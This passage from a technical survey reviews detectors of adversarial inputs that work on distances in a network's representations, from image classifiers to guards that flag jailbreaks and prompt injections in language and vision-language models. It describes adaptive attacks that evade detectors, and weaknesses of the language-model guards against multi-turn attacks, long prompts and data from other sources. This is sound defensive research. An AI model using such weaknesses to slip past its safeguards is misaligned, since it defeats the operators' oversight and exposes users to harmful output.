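| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.955 | 0.964 | 0.954 |
| SVHN, untargeted | 0.954 | 0.957 | 0.952 |
| mini-ImageNet, untargeted | 0.790 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.517 | 0.858 | 0.878 |

The untargeted tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN used eight subspaces, with centroids computed from only 400 clean images. With 32 subspaces, the AUC for PGD on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.980. The method did much worse on mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, even with 32 subspaces and 2,000 clean images.

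Targeted attacks were harder to detect here, whereas Massoli and colleagues found untargeted ones harder. The difference makes sense if untargeted attacks stop just past a class boundary. An image there is nearly equidistant from two centroids, so its nearest class changes from one subspace to another, but it has not moved far enough to leave a clear trace across the layers. The two methods could therefore complement each other.

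Drenkow and colleagues report far better results for their method than for LID and a Mahalanobis detector, but they changed both to train only on clean images. This makes the comparison fair for an engineer who has no adversarial examples, but it is weak evidence about the original versions. They also left out clean images that the network misclassified. Many of those probably lie near class boundaries, where this method would tend to flag them, so the false-positive rate in use could be higher.

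### Comparing two kinds of distance

*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) looks for disagreement between two distance measures instead of between subspaces. The detector rescales each representation so that its entries are positive and add up to 1, then finds the nearest class prototype under each measure. The first measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_i c_i \ln(c_i/p_i)$ for a prototype $c$ and an input $p$, which is sensitive to small changes spread over many features. The second counts the features that differ by more than a set fraction of the average difference, so it is sensitive to large changes in a few features. If the two nearest prototypes belong to different classes, the detector flags the image. Li and Shoukry first fine-tune the network on clean images so that both measures usually give the same class.

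Against PGD with a limit of 2/255, the basic version caught 81% of attacks on CIFAR-10, and 94% of the images it flagged were adversarial. If half the test images were clean, this means it wrongly flagged about 5% of clean images. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it caught 85% of attacks but would have flagged about 44% of clean images. The method took less than 1.09 seconds to process a batch of 128 images, or under 9 milliseconds per image.

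Li and Shoukry also prove that a small enough change to the representation cannot fool both measures if the prototypes of the true and wrong classes differ enough in at least one feature. The detector caught every attack that met the theorem's conditions, but only 510 of 5,000 Tiny-ImageNet images met them at this limit. An operator cannot check the conditions for a suspicious image because they depend on its true class.

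### Several prototypes per class

A class that forms several clusters may need more than one reference point. *Similarity-based Deep Neural Network to Detect Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks*, by Soares, Angelov and Suri, presents Sim-DNN, a method that automatically chooses several prototypes for each class. Sim-DNN goes through the training images one at a time, using representations from the VGG-16 network. It gives each image a density score, which is higher the closer the image is to the overall mean. An image becomes a new prototype if no existing prototype has a higher score, or if none has a lower one. Otherwise, it is averaged into the nearest prototype.

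For a new image $x$, the similarity to prototype $\pi_j$ is

$$S_j = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert x - \pi_j\rVert^2 / \sigma_j^2},$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ describes the spread of the data around the prototype. The score $\lambda$ is the similarity to the nearest prototype divided by the sum of the similarities to all of them. Sim-DNN flags the image if $\lambda$ is more than $m$ standard deviations below the average for the images it has seen so far.

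Suppose there are three prototypes, each with $\sigma_j^2 = 4$, and that $\lambda$ normally averages 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With $m = 3$, the threshold is 0.50. An image at distances 1, 4 and 4 has similarities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so its $\lambda$ is 0.67 and it passes. For an image at distances 2, 2.5 and 4, $\lambda$ is 0.46, so Sim-DNN flags it. An image at distances 10, 20 and 20 is far from every prototype, but its $\lambda$ is 0.66, so it also passes. Dividing by the sum removes most of the information about absolute distance, which is often the best sign of an out-of-distribution input.

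Soares and colleagues tested Sim-DNN on ImageNet photographs that are especially easy to attack. It scored 89.9% on clean images, 71% to 74% on FGSM, 66% to 71% on PGD and 73% to 81% on DDN, an attack that searches for small $L_2$ changes. Within each attack, the score rose with the strength setting, presumably because larger changes push an image further from its prototype. The score was therefore lowest for the changes that are hardest for people to notice.

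The paper compares these figures with ordinary classifiers, several of which scored 0% under PGD. The comparison favours Sim-DNN, because it gets credit for flagging an attacked image, while a classifier without a detector can only succeed by labelling the image correctly. The results therefore do not show that Sim-DNN is better than other detectors. Its moving average is another weakness, since a long run of low-scoring attacks would lower it and make later attacks easier to miss.

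## Training the reference points or the distance space

The training data determine the position of a medoid or centroid, which may not be the best one for telling clean inputs from altered ones. The distances aren't optimised for detecting attacks either, because the network learned its representations for classifying images. Training can improve both. Trained reference points can replace thousands of stored examples, and a trained space can make an input's neighbours more informative while shortening the vectors.

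### From support vectors to trained prototypes

Neural Reject (NR), a detector that Melis and colleagues proposed in 2017, attaches a support vector machine (SVM) near the end of a network. An SVM is a classifier that keeps some of its training examples, called support vectors, and scores a new input by how close it is to them. Deep Neural Rejection (DNR), from Sotgiu and colleagues in 2020, attaches SVMs to several layers and feeds their scores into one more SVM, the combiner. For an input with representation $z$, the score for one class is

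$$s(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\lVert z - z_i\rVert^2\right) + b,$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the support vectors, $\alpha_i$ is the weight of each, $b$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly a support vector's influence fades with distance. Far from all the support vectors every term is close to zero, so no class scores highly. The detector rejects an input whose best class score is below a threshold.

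The number of support vectors tends to grow with the training set. Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2022), in *FADER*, replace each SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose score looks almost the same:

$$s(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n'} \beta_i \exp\!\left(-\gamma_i\,\lVert z - \mu_i\rVert^2\right) + b.$$

The differences lie in what training can change:

| Quantity | SVM | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
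| Number of points | Results from training | The engineer fixes it in advance |
| Position of each point | Always a training example | Trained |
| Width | One $\gamma$ for all points, chosen by trial on held-out data | One $\gamma_i$ per point, trained |
| Weights and constant | Trained | Trained |

Suppose the examples of a class are spread evenly from 0 to 10 along a line. With $\gamma = 1$, a point's influence falls to 0.37 of its maximum at distance 1, so covering the class to that level takes five support vectors, at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. A single prototype at 5 with $\gamma_i = 0.04$ covers the same range, because its influence does not fall to 0.37 until distance 5. In a two-dimensional example with three classes, Crecchi and colleagues replaced 34 support vectors with three prototypes, one per class.

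### How many points training can remove

Crecchi and colleagues reported results for MNIST and CIFAR-10 in a 2020 preprint, and the journal version adds ImageNet10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They trained every detector on 10,000 clean images and no adversarial ones. The table counts the stored points in all parts of each detector, including the combiner. (The paper prints lower totals for DNR on MNIST and ImageNet10, which leave out some layers.)

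| Dataset | Detector | Points in SVMs | Points in RBF networks | Clean accuracy before, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NR | 736 | 10 | 0.984, 0.985 |
| CIFAR-10 | NR | 5,257 | 100 | 0.915, 0.911 |
| ImageNet10 | NR | 4,103 | 50 | 0.894, 0.882 |
| MNIST | DNR | 14,567 | 560 | 0.961, 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10 | DNR | 25,555 | 1,000 | 0.913, 0.892 |
| ImageNet10 | DNR | 18,957 | 550 | 0.894, 0.874 |

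With ten prototypes for MNIST, one per digit, accuracy did not fall. On the two harder datasets, it fell by between 0.4 and 2.1 percentage points. These figures measure how well the detector classifies clean images, not how often it wrongly rejects them. Crecchi and colleagues set the threshold to reject 10% of clean images, so accuracies above 0.9 would be impossible if those rejections counted as errors.

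The 73-fold reduction on MNIST is relative to SVMs, which had already discarded part of their training data. Crecchi and colleagues describe DkNN as a detector of the same general design, but they did not compress it or compare against it. Their result therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a nearest-neighbour detector would lose if a few prototypes replaced its reference set.

### Fewer prototypes and measured time

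Running time improved much less than the number of points. These are the times to process 5,000 images, including the classifier's own work:

| Dataset | Classifier alone | NR before, after | DNR before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.56 s | 0.67 s, 0.57 s | 5.28 s, 2.05 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.21 s | 2.58 s, 1.26 s | 16.93 s, 4.89 s |
| ImageNet10 | 15.45 s | 20.54 s, 15.84 s | 73.34 s, 50.07 s |

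On ImageNet10, reducing the number of points by a factor of 82 made NR only 1.3 times as fast. The largest speedup in the table is 3.5 times, for DNR on CIFAR-10.

Part of the explanation is that compressing the detector does not reduce the classifier's running time. This accounts for nearly all of the effect in NR, whose time on CIFAR-10, excluding the classifier, fell from about 1.36 seconds to 0.05. DNR's time, also excluding the classifier, fell only from 15.7 seconds to 3.7 on CIFAR-10, an improvement of 4.3 times from using 26 times fewer points.

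The points also differ in length. In the CIFAR-10 version of DNR, half of the 1,000 remaining prototypes belong to the layer with the longest vectors, 4,096 numbers each. The arithmetic and the memory therefore both fall by a factor of 14, with memory dropping from 311 to 22 megabytes, but the running time falls by a factor of only 4.3. Some of the remaining time probably goes on work that doesn't depend on the number of prototypes, such as moving activations from the graphics processor, which ran the classifier, to the ordinary processor, which ran the detectors. On ImageNet10 the compressed DNR added about 7 milliseconds per image, far longer than the roughly 2 million steps of its distance calculations should take.

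The number of prototypes is therefore a poor guide to latency. However, the number and length of the prototypes together do predict memory use, which may be the tighter limit on a small embedded device.

### FADER against an informed attacker

An attacker who knows about the detector has to produce a wrong class without triggering a rejection. If $y$ is the true class, the attack of Crecchi and colleagues minimises

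$$\Omega(x') = s_y(x') - \max_{j \ne y,\; j \ne \text{reject}} s_j(x')$$

over all images $x'$ within an $L_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. This lowers the score of the true class and raises that of the strongest wrong class, ignoring the reject option.

Ordinary PGD can get stuck inside a rejection region, where all the exponentials are close to zero and the gradient gives hardly any direction. Crecchi and colleagues therefore try a series of step sizes at every iteration, each double the last, and keep the one that works best. They call this version PGD-LS, for line search.

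In the table, an attacked image counts as a success for the defender if the system either rejects it or gives the right class. The first figure in each cell is for PGD-LS and the second for ordinary PGD:

| System | MNIST, $\varepsilon = 1.5$ | CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | ImageNet10, $\varepsilon = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 20%, 25% | 42%, 38% | 23%, 24% |
| NR | 60%, 82% | 46%, 43% | 41%, 43% |
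| NR, compressed | 59%, 84% | 46%, 40% | 40%, 51% |
| DNR | 71%, 100% | 53%, 95% | 55%, 58% |
| DNR, compressed | 62%, 74% | 45%, 40% | 55%, 56% |

NR lost at most one point under PGD-LS when compressed. DNR lost 9 points on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10, where the compressed version was only 3 points better than no detector. Crecchi and colleagues describe the compressed detectors as comparable to the originals under attack, which is fair for NR but overstates how well compressed DNR performed.

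Ordinary PGD would have overstated how much compression weakens DNR. On CIFAR-10 it makes the original DNR look 55 points better than the compressed one, but most of that gap arises because the attack gets stuck on the original. A prototype network may be easier to attack simply because its scores change more smoothly, so any test of a shortcut needs an attack that works both with and without the shortcut.

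### An encoder that clusters the classes

FADER moves the reference points but leaves them in the network's own space. *Deep Latent Defence* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) instead keeps the stored training examples and trains a new space in which to look for neighbours.

They start from a network with adversarial training, which means that its training data included PGD images with their correct labels. Beside an early layer they add an encoder, a small network that shortens the layer's output to 10 numbers for MNIST or 100 for SVHN. During training, a decoder expands the short vector again and passes it back into the original network, whose weights stay fixed. The loss has two parts:

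$$J = J_{\text{CE}} + J_{\text{c}}.$$

$J_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification error after this detour, which forces the short vector to keep the information that the rest of the network needs. $J_{\text{c}}$ is a contrastive loss on pairs of images. If their short vectors are a distance $D$ apart, then

$$J_{\text{c}} = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2} D^2 & \text{for two images of the same class,} \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\, m - D)^2 & \text{for images of different classes.}\end{cases}$$

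With $m = 1$, as in the paper, two panda images at distance 0.6 add 0.18 to the loss, so training pulls their vectors together. A panda image and a bus image at distance 0.6 add 0.08, so training pushes their vectors apart. At distance 1 or more, the panda and bus images add nothing. A second encoder, which the engineer discards after training, produces the vector for the other image in each pair. The encoders also train on adversarial images.

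After training, the detector finds the input's 10 nearest training examples in each short space and counts the labels that disagree with the network's prediction, as DkNN does. It adds the counts from all the encoders and compares the total with a threshold derived from 750 clean images. Zizzo and colleagues exclude training images from each reference set if the network misclassifies them when their representations go through the encoder and decoder. This improved both the true-positive and false-positive rates. Adding adversarial images to the reference set made detection worse.

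This approach reduces computation by shortening the vectors rather than by using fewer points. Searching 60,000 vectors of 10 numbers in each of three spaces takes 1.8 million steps per image, far fewer than searching the raw activations would. Zizzo and colleagues found that lengthening these vectors led to fewer false alarms but also fewer detected attacks.

They used three encoders for MNIST and two for SVHN, all on the first layers, because deeper ones added little, in line with the PGD measurements of Pócoš and colleagues. The table gives the network's accuracy on attacked images, the share that the network classified correctly or the detector flagged, and the AUC:

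| Dataset | Attack | Network alone | With detector | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 91.2% | 97.6% | 0.990 |
| MNIST | CW | 11.7% | 96.1% | 0.990 |
| MNIST | Informed attacker | 92.7% | 95.6% | 0.982 |
| SVHN | PGD | 22.6% | 79.7% | 0.906 |
| SVHN | CW | 3.2% | 99.4% | 0.993 |
| SVHN | Informed attacker | 28.9% | 51.3% | 0.811 |

The detector wrongly flagged 2.0% of clean MNIST images and 10.0% of clean SVHN images. The network had misclassified half of these false alarms on MNIST and about 40% on SVHN, so rejecting those images does less harm.

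A neighbour count has no gradient, so the informed attacker uses the centroid of the wrong class as a target instead. Once the image fools the classifier, the attack moves its short vector towards that centroid in every encoder's space, where most neighbours will have that class's label. On SVHN, nearly half of these images got past both the classifier and the detector. Training had clustered each class around its centroid, which may have helped the attack by giving it an obvious target.

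On MNIST, most of the performance under $L_\infty$ attacks came from the network's adversarial training, and the detector added 3 to 6 points. That gain, rather than the combined figure, measures the detector's contribution.

### Attaching a contrastive network to each layer

U-CAN (unsupervised adversarial detection via contrastive auxiliary networks) trains a space for each chosen layer using only clean images. In *Pulling Back the Curtain*, Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025) leave the classifier unchanged and attach a small block to each of these layers. The block combines the layer's features into a smaller or more convenient set, averages each new feature over all positions in the image, and rescales the resulting vector to length 1.

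Training uses ArcFace, a loss that other researchers designed for face recognition. Each block has one trainable centre per class, also of length 1. If $\theta_j$ is the angle between an image's vector and the centre of class $j$, and $y$ is the correct class, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}.$$

The constant $s$ sets the scale, and the margin $m$ makes the training task harder. With a margin of 20 degrees, for example, the loss treats an image 40 degrees from its own centre as if it were 60 degrees away, which lowers the cosine from 0.77 to 0.50. Training therefore has to pull the image closer to its centre than ordinary classification would require. Mizrahi and colleagues expect this tight clustering to make the small shifts from an attack easier to see.

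The class centres serve the same purpose as the medoids and centroids in fixed-pivot detectors, but they are trained. A detector could use only the cosines to these centres, but in their experiments Mizrahi and colleagues feed the new vectors or cosines to DkNN or DNR. U-CAN therefore adds to those detectors, which still need their reference sets. U-CAN keeps only the later blocks, starting from a layer where the classes separate well on validation images.

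They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 13,751 mammal photographs in 45 classes, and six ImageNet classes. For each dataset they trained ResNet-50, VGG-16 and a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are adversarial) and recall (here the true-positive rate, not the recall of a search):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

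The table shows averages over the nine combinations of network and dataset at a limit of 8/255. These are calculated from the individual scores because a few of the averages printed in the paper don't match those scores.

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 84.4 | 91.0 | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| DkNN | 72.8 | 86.4 | 80.7 | 78.7 |
| DkNN with U-CAN | 79.8 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 83.6 |
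| DNR | 68.9 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| DNR with U-CAN | 79.7 | 95.1 | 88.3 | 86.5 |

U-CAN raised the average for both detectors on every attack. But an F1 of 70 is only slightly better than flagging every image, which scores 66.7 if half the test images are adversarial (50% precision and 100% recall). Many of DNR's individual scores are within half a point of 66.7, so in those cases it did about as well by this measure as flagging every image.

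DNR's performance varies widely between networks, which its averages don't show. Against PGD on the same ImageNet images, it scored 66.4 with the vision transformer and 99.4 with ResNet-50. Adding U-CAN raised the vision transformer score to 98.9 but lowered the ResNet-50 score to 96.9. U-CAN seems to help DNR mainly by making it more reliable across networks rather than by raising its best score.

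All these scores use the threshold that gave the best F1 on the attacks being tested, which an operator could not know in advance. Mizrahi and colleagues do not report running times or a test against an attacker who knows about U-CAN. They also found training slow, with up to 1,500 passes through the data, compared with 250 for the classifiers.

### Comparing a prompt with benign and malicious examples

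Researchers have applied the same methods to language models and to vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Attacks on these models are mostly jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse. A jailbreak need not be a slightly altered version of a harmless prompt. The model also outputs free text instead of one class from a list, so there is no predicted label to compare with the neighbours' labels. Researchers usually solve this by labelling the reference examples benign or malicious, which requires collecting known attacks.

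A detector could avoid that by storing only benign prompts and flagging whatever lies far from them. But it could then flag harmless inputs just because they are unfamiliar. In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2025) show this with JailDAM, an earlier detector that trains on benign data. When they added unfamiliar harmless inputs to its test, such as questions about medical images, its AUC fell from 0.913 to 0.706. Its precision fell from 95% to 57%, so 43% of the inputs it flagged were harmless.

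Their own method, Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), measures distance to both groups. It uses the representation of the prompt's last token (a word or word fragment) because it reflects the whole prompt and is available before the model starts to answer. To choose a layer, they compared pairs of nearly identical prompts, one benign and one malicious, and found that layers in the middle of the network separated the two groups best.

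RCS then trains a three-layer network to shorten the representation from, for example, 4,096 numbers to 256. Write $g(x)$ for the short vector of prompt $x$. The first part of the loss gathers prompts from the same dataset and separates those from different datasets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dataset}} = \sum_{\text{same}} \lVert g(x_i) - g(x_j)\rVert_2 + \sum_{\text{different}} \max\bigl(0,\; m_d - \lVert g(x_i) - g(x_j)\rVert_2\bigr).$$

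The second pushes the average benign vector away from the average malicious one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \max\bigl(0,\; m_s - \lVert \mu_{\text{benign}} - \mu_{\text{malicious}}\rVert_2\bigr).$$

Here $m_d$ and $m_s$ are margins, and the second part gets about five times the weight of the first. Removing either part made detection markedly worse.

The neighbour version of the score, KCD (K-nearest contrastive detection), rescales $g(x)$ to length 1 and calls the result $z$. It then computes

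$$s(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)}^{\text{benign}}\rVert_2 - \lVert z - z_{(k)}^{\text{malicious}}\rVert_2,$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest example in each group and $k = 50$. A high score means that the prompt is closer to the attacks. Suppose an unfamiliar medical question is 0.9 from its 50th benign neighbour and 1.1 from its 50th malicious one. Its score is −0.2, so a threshold of 0 accepts it, while a detector that flagged any prompt more than 0.7 from the benign examples would not. The second version, MCD, replaces the neighbour distances with Mahalanobis distances to the nearest benign and malicious datasets, each of which it treats as a single cloud of points.

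### Results on attacks of an unseen type

To test generalisation, Hua and colleagues trained on two families of attack from a large jailbreak collection and tested on a third, alongside other text and image sources. They repeated each test 20 times with different random starting points. The table shows the best layer for each method by AUC, with rates at a threshold set on training data:

| Model | Method | AUC | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
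|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | KCD | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| LLaVA | MCD | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| LLaVA | HiddenDetect | 0.901 | 79.9% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | KCD | 0.963 | 96.1% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | MCD | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | HiddenDetect | 0.799 | 85.4% | 37.3% |

Both RCS versions clearly beat HiddenDetect, another detector that uses the model's internal representations, but their false-positive rates are too high for a busy service. If 100 of 10,000 prompts were jailbreaks, KCD on LLaVA would catch 94 of them and flag about 1,000 harmless prompts, so only about one flagged prompt in twelve would be a jailbreak. Hua and colleagues point out that an operator can choose a stricter threshold, but the AUC alone isn't enough to tell how many attacks the detector would then catch.

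The projection also makes results vary between runs. On LLaVA, KCD's false-positive rate had a standard deviation of 6.1 points across runs, and the best run had a rate of 1.7%. Hua and colleagues attribute this to the size of the projection network, which has about a million weights but is trained on only 2,000 examples.

The method can still miss unseen attacks if they differ enough from those in the training data. Both versions failed on multi-turn attacks, in which each message looks harmless and the harmful purpose emerges gradually. Adding just 5 to 10 examples of such attacks to the training data sharply improved detection.

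KCD added 26 milliseconds to a 638-millisecond forward pass, or about 4%. The projection took 22 of those milliseconds and the neighbour search took 4. MCD took 36 milliseconds, so the statistical summary was slower than the search it replaces. With vectors this short and a reference set this small, avoiding exhaustive search saves no time.

### Guards without a trained projection

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) drops the trained projection. At each of several consecutive layers, its detector finds between 3 and 11 nearest neighbours of the last token's representation and calculates the share that are malicious. It then averages these shares over the layers. The reference set holds about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples. The malicious examples include prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a document or image to override the operator's.

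They ran KCD on the same data and models, with the mean of three training runs for each result:

| Model | Method | F1 | Balanced accuracy | False positives, text | False positives, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | KCD | 0.91 | 0.871 | 32% | 9% |
| Phi-3.5 | SALLIE | 0.87 | 0.875 | 0.5% | 11% |
| Gemma-3 | KCD | 0.81 | 0.80 | 4% | 34% |
| Gemma-3 | SALLIE | 0.84 | 0.85 | 6% | 0% |
| SmolVLM2 | KCD | 0.18 | 0.54 | 7% | 1% |
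| SmolVLM2 | SALLIE | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.2% | 0% |

The simpler method has slightly higher balanced accuracy (the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of benign inputs accepted) on Phi-3.5 and clearly higher on the other two models. The results on Phi-3.5 mostly reflect different trade-offs, since SALLIE missed 39% of text jailbreaks there and KCD missed 17%. Hua and colleagues found their projection much better than principal component analysis or no shortening. The two findings are hard to reconcile, though Azov and colleagues had far more reference data, averaged over many layers and ran their competitor's method themselves.

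Every threshold in this comparison was chosen to keep false positives to 0.1% or less on validation data, where possible. On test data from other sources, the false positive rate reached 11% for SALLIE and 34% for KCD. A change of source can also make a detector miss attacks. On Gemma-3, SALLIE caught nearly all the attacks in one collection of visual prompt injections and none of the 140 in another.

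Without a projection, the search becomes slow again. On images, SALLIE searches 17 layers of Gemma-3 with vectors of 2,560 numbers, which requires about 2.8 billion steps per input and took 1,024 milliseconds. Shortening the vectors to 64 numbers with principal component analysis cut the time to under 50 milliseconds and barely changed the validation results. Principal component analysis can therefore provide much of the speed benefit of a trained projection without the training.

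kNNGuard saves time by keeping very few examples. Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, present it as a guard that an operator can adapt to a new policy by supplying example prompts, with no training. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, sets out the calculation. The reference set has 50 allowed and 50 forbidden prompts. At each of nine layers, the 13 nearest examples vote with weights $1/d_i$, where $d_i$ is the cosine distance. The guard then averages the layers, giving more weight to those with a higher

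$$J = \frac{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0\rVert_2^2}{W},$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the means of the allowed and forbidden examples and $W$ measures their spread around those means. A second score uses vectors from a separate small text model, and the guard combines the two according to how far each is from 0.5. For a model with 2,560 numbers per layer, the main search takes 2.3 million steps, which is negligible beside running the model.

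Such a small reference set covers only a narrow range of inputs. Ronchetti tested the guard with examples of up to 256 tokens on two models with about 4 billion parameters. In a test on harmful content, the average AUC of the neighbour vote was 0.742 for short prompts but 0.554 for those over 1,000 tokens. In a test of whether answers agreed with a source document, it fell from 0.994 for short inputs to 0.556 for long ones. Representations of the last token shift as a prompt gets longer, so even harmless long prompts end up far from every example. A change of subject may account for some of the fall in the second test, because the short examples came from one question-answering collection and the long inputs probably came largely from others.

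Adding a second reference set of longer prompts, and choosing between the two sets by prompt length, raised the AUC on long harmful prompts to 0.722 without slowing the guard. Scoring the prompt at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it to 0.828, presumably because the guard could detect a harmful passage in the middle without relying on the last token. These changes worked less well for checking answers against long documents, where the best AUC from the model's representations was 0.607.

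*Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) treats a breach of an organisation's policy as an out-of-distribution input. It whitens the model's activations, which requires a statistical summary of the data instead of a list of examples, so it does not search for neighbours.

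## Summarising the training data by means, covariances and kernel maps

To build a statistical summary, the engineer passes once through the training images and stores each class's average representation, along with a matrix describing how representations vary around these averages. The engineer can then delete the reference set.

For a layer with 512 features and 10 classes, the class averages contain 5,120 numbers and the covariance matrix 262,144, which together take about 1 megabyte. Storing the feature vectors of 50,000 training images would take 102 megabytes. The summary's size doesn't depend on the number of training images, but it grows with the square of the number of features. An early layer with 50,000 activations would need a matrix of 2.5 billion numbers, or 10 gigabytes, so designers usually average each feature over all positions in the image first.

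### Euclidean distance after whitening

The matrix is the covariance of the representations. For vectors $z_1, \dots, z_N$ with mean $\mu$, it is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - \mu)(z_i - \mu)^{\top}.$$

The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record how pairs of features vary together. Euclidean distance does not use this information, so a difference of one unit counts the same in a direction where normal images vary widely as in one where they hardly vary.

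Whitening corrects this by giving the data a variance of 1 in every direction. Any covariance matrix splits into $\Sigma = U\Lambda U^{\top}$, where the columns $u_i$ of $U$ are perpendicular directions, called principal components, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the variance $\lambda_i$ along each of them. The whitening transform is

$$w(z) = \Lambda^{-1/2} U^{\top}(z - \mu).$$

Multiplying by $U^{\top}$ rotates the data so that its coordinates are uncorrelated, and $\Lambda^{-1/2}$ divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The squared Euclidean length of the result is

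$$\lVert w(z)\rVert_2^2 = (z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad y_i = u_i^{\top}(z-\mu).$$

Its square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936.

Suppose the data have variance 4 along one axis and 0.25 along the other. A point at Euclidean distance 1 from the mean along the first axis has a Mahalanobis distance of $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$. A point equally far along the second has a Mahalanobis distance of $\sqrt{1/0.25} = 2$, because it is much more unusual for these data. *MAHA-z* (2026), which uses this distance to find similar galaxies, gives an example from real measurements in which two galaxies equally far from a third in colour have Mahalanobis distances of 1.17 and 2.27.

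If the data follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, the log probability density at $z$ is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance. Flagging inputs beyond a certain distance is then the same as flagging those with low density under the fitted distribution.

### Fitting a Gaussian to each class at every layer

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on this distance. At the end of each block of the network, the engineer computes the mean $\mu_c$ of every class and one covariance matrix that all the classes share:

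$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\ \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} (z_i - \mu_c)(z_i - \mu_c)^{\top}.$$

For each new input, the detector then

1. finds the class whose mean is closest by Mahalanobis distance at that layer,
2. changes every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that reduces this distance,
3. runs the changed image through the network and records the layer score $M_\ell = -\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$, and
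4. adds up the layer scores with weights $\alpha_\ell$, which a logistic regression has learned from clean and abnormal images.

CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, and a covariance matrix for 512 features estimated from 500 images has no inverse. Sharing one matrix across classes avoids this problem because it can be estimated from all 50,000 training images.

Lee and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. Expanding the squared distance gives a term $z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z$, which is the same for every class and cancels when the classes are compared. This leaves a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, the same form that a network's last layer uses to score classes. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore lead to an ordinary last layer, but an ordinary last layer does not imply Gaussian classes, since it can separate classes of many other shapes. To support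 the assumption, Lee and colleagues showed that choosing the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the network itself.

The pixel change in step 2 is FGSM in reverse, because it makes the input look more normal. It turned out to widen the gap between normal and abnormal inputs. In one test, a network trained on CIFAR-10 received house numbers from SVHN, with the threshold set to accept 95% of clean images:

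| Version of the detector | House numbers flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 54.5% | 0.939 |
| Last layer, with pixel change | 92.3% | 0.983 |
| All layers | 91.5% | 0.984 |
| All layers, with pixel change | 96.4% | 0.991 |

The basic score was mediocre, but either addition alone corrected most of the weakness. The pixel change takes much more computation, though, because each layer needs its own gradient and another run through the network up to that layer. An engineer who adopted this method to save computation could omit the pixel change, which would lower the result by about 5 points in this test.

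Calculating the distances can also take a lot of computation. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of medical images, applied the Mahalanobis detector to three layers of two convolutional networks but to only one layer of a vision transformer, because using more layers would have required too much computation. It also reports that the detector was less accurate than the study's own method and raised more false alarms.

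The regression makes the detector's performance depend on the abnormal images it trained on. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the detector flagged 91.9% of SVHN images when Lee and colleagues tuned it on SVHN examples, but 41.9% when they tuned it on FGSM images.

### Why directions with little variance matter

The shared-covariance assumption is implausible. A network's last layer distinguishes representations more by direction than by length, so each class's representations tend to spread outwards from the origin along a line, and classes that spread in different directions cannot have the same covariance. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, try to explain why the method works anyway.

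They split the 512 features at the end of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 into principal components. The first 9 accounted for about 70% of the variance. A simple classifier using only those 9 reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512, while one using only the other 503 reached 20.5%. (The means of ten classes span at most nine dimensions, which may be why nine components are enough.) For detecting SVHN images, the components swapped roles:

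| Score at the last layer | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all 512 components | 0.939 |
| Mahalanobis, components 1 to 9 | 0.881 |
| Mahalanobis, components 10 to 512 | 0.941 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.893 |

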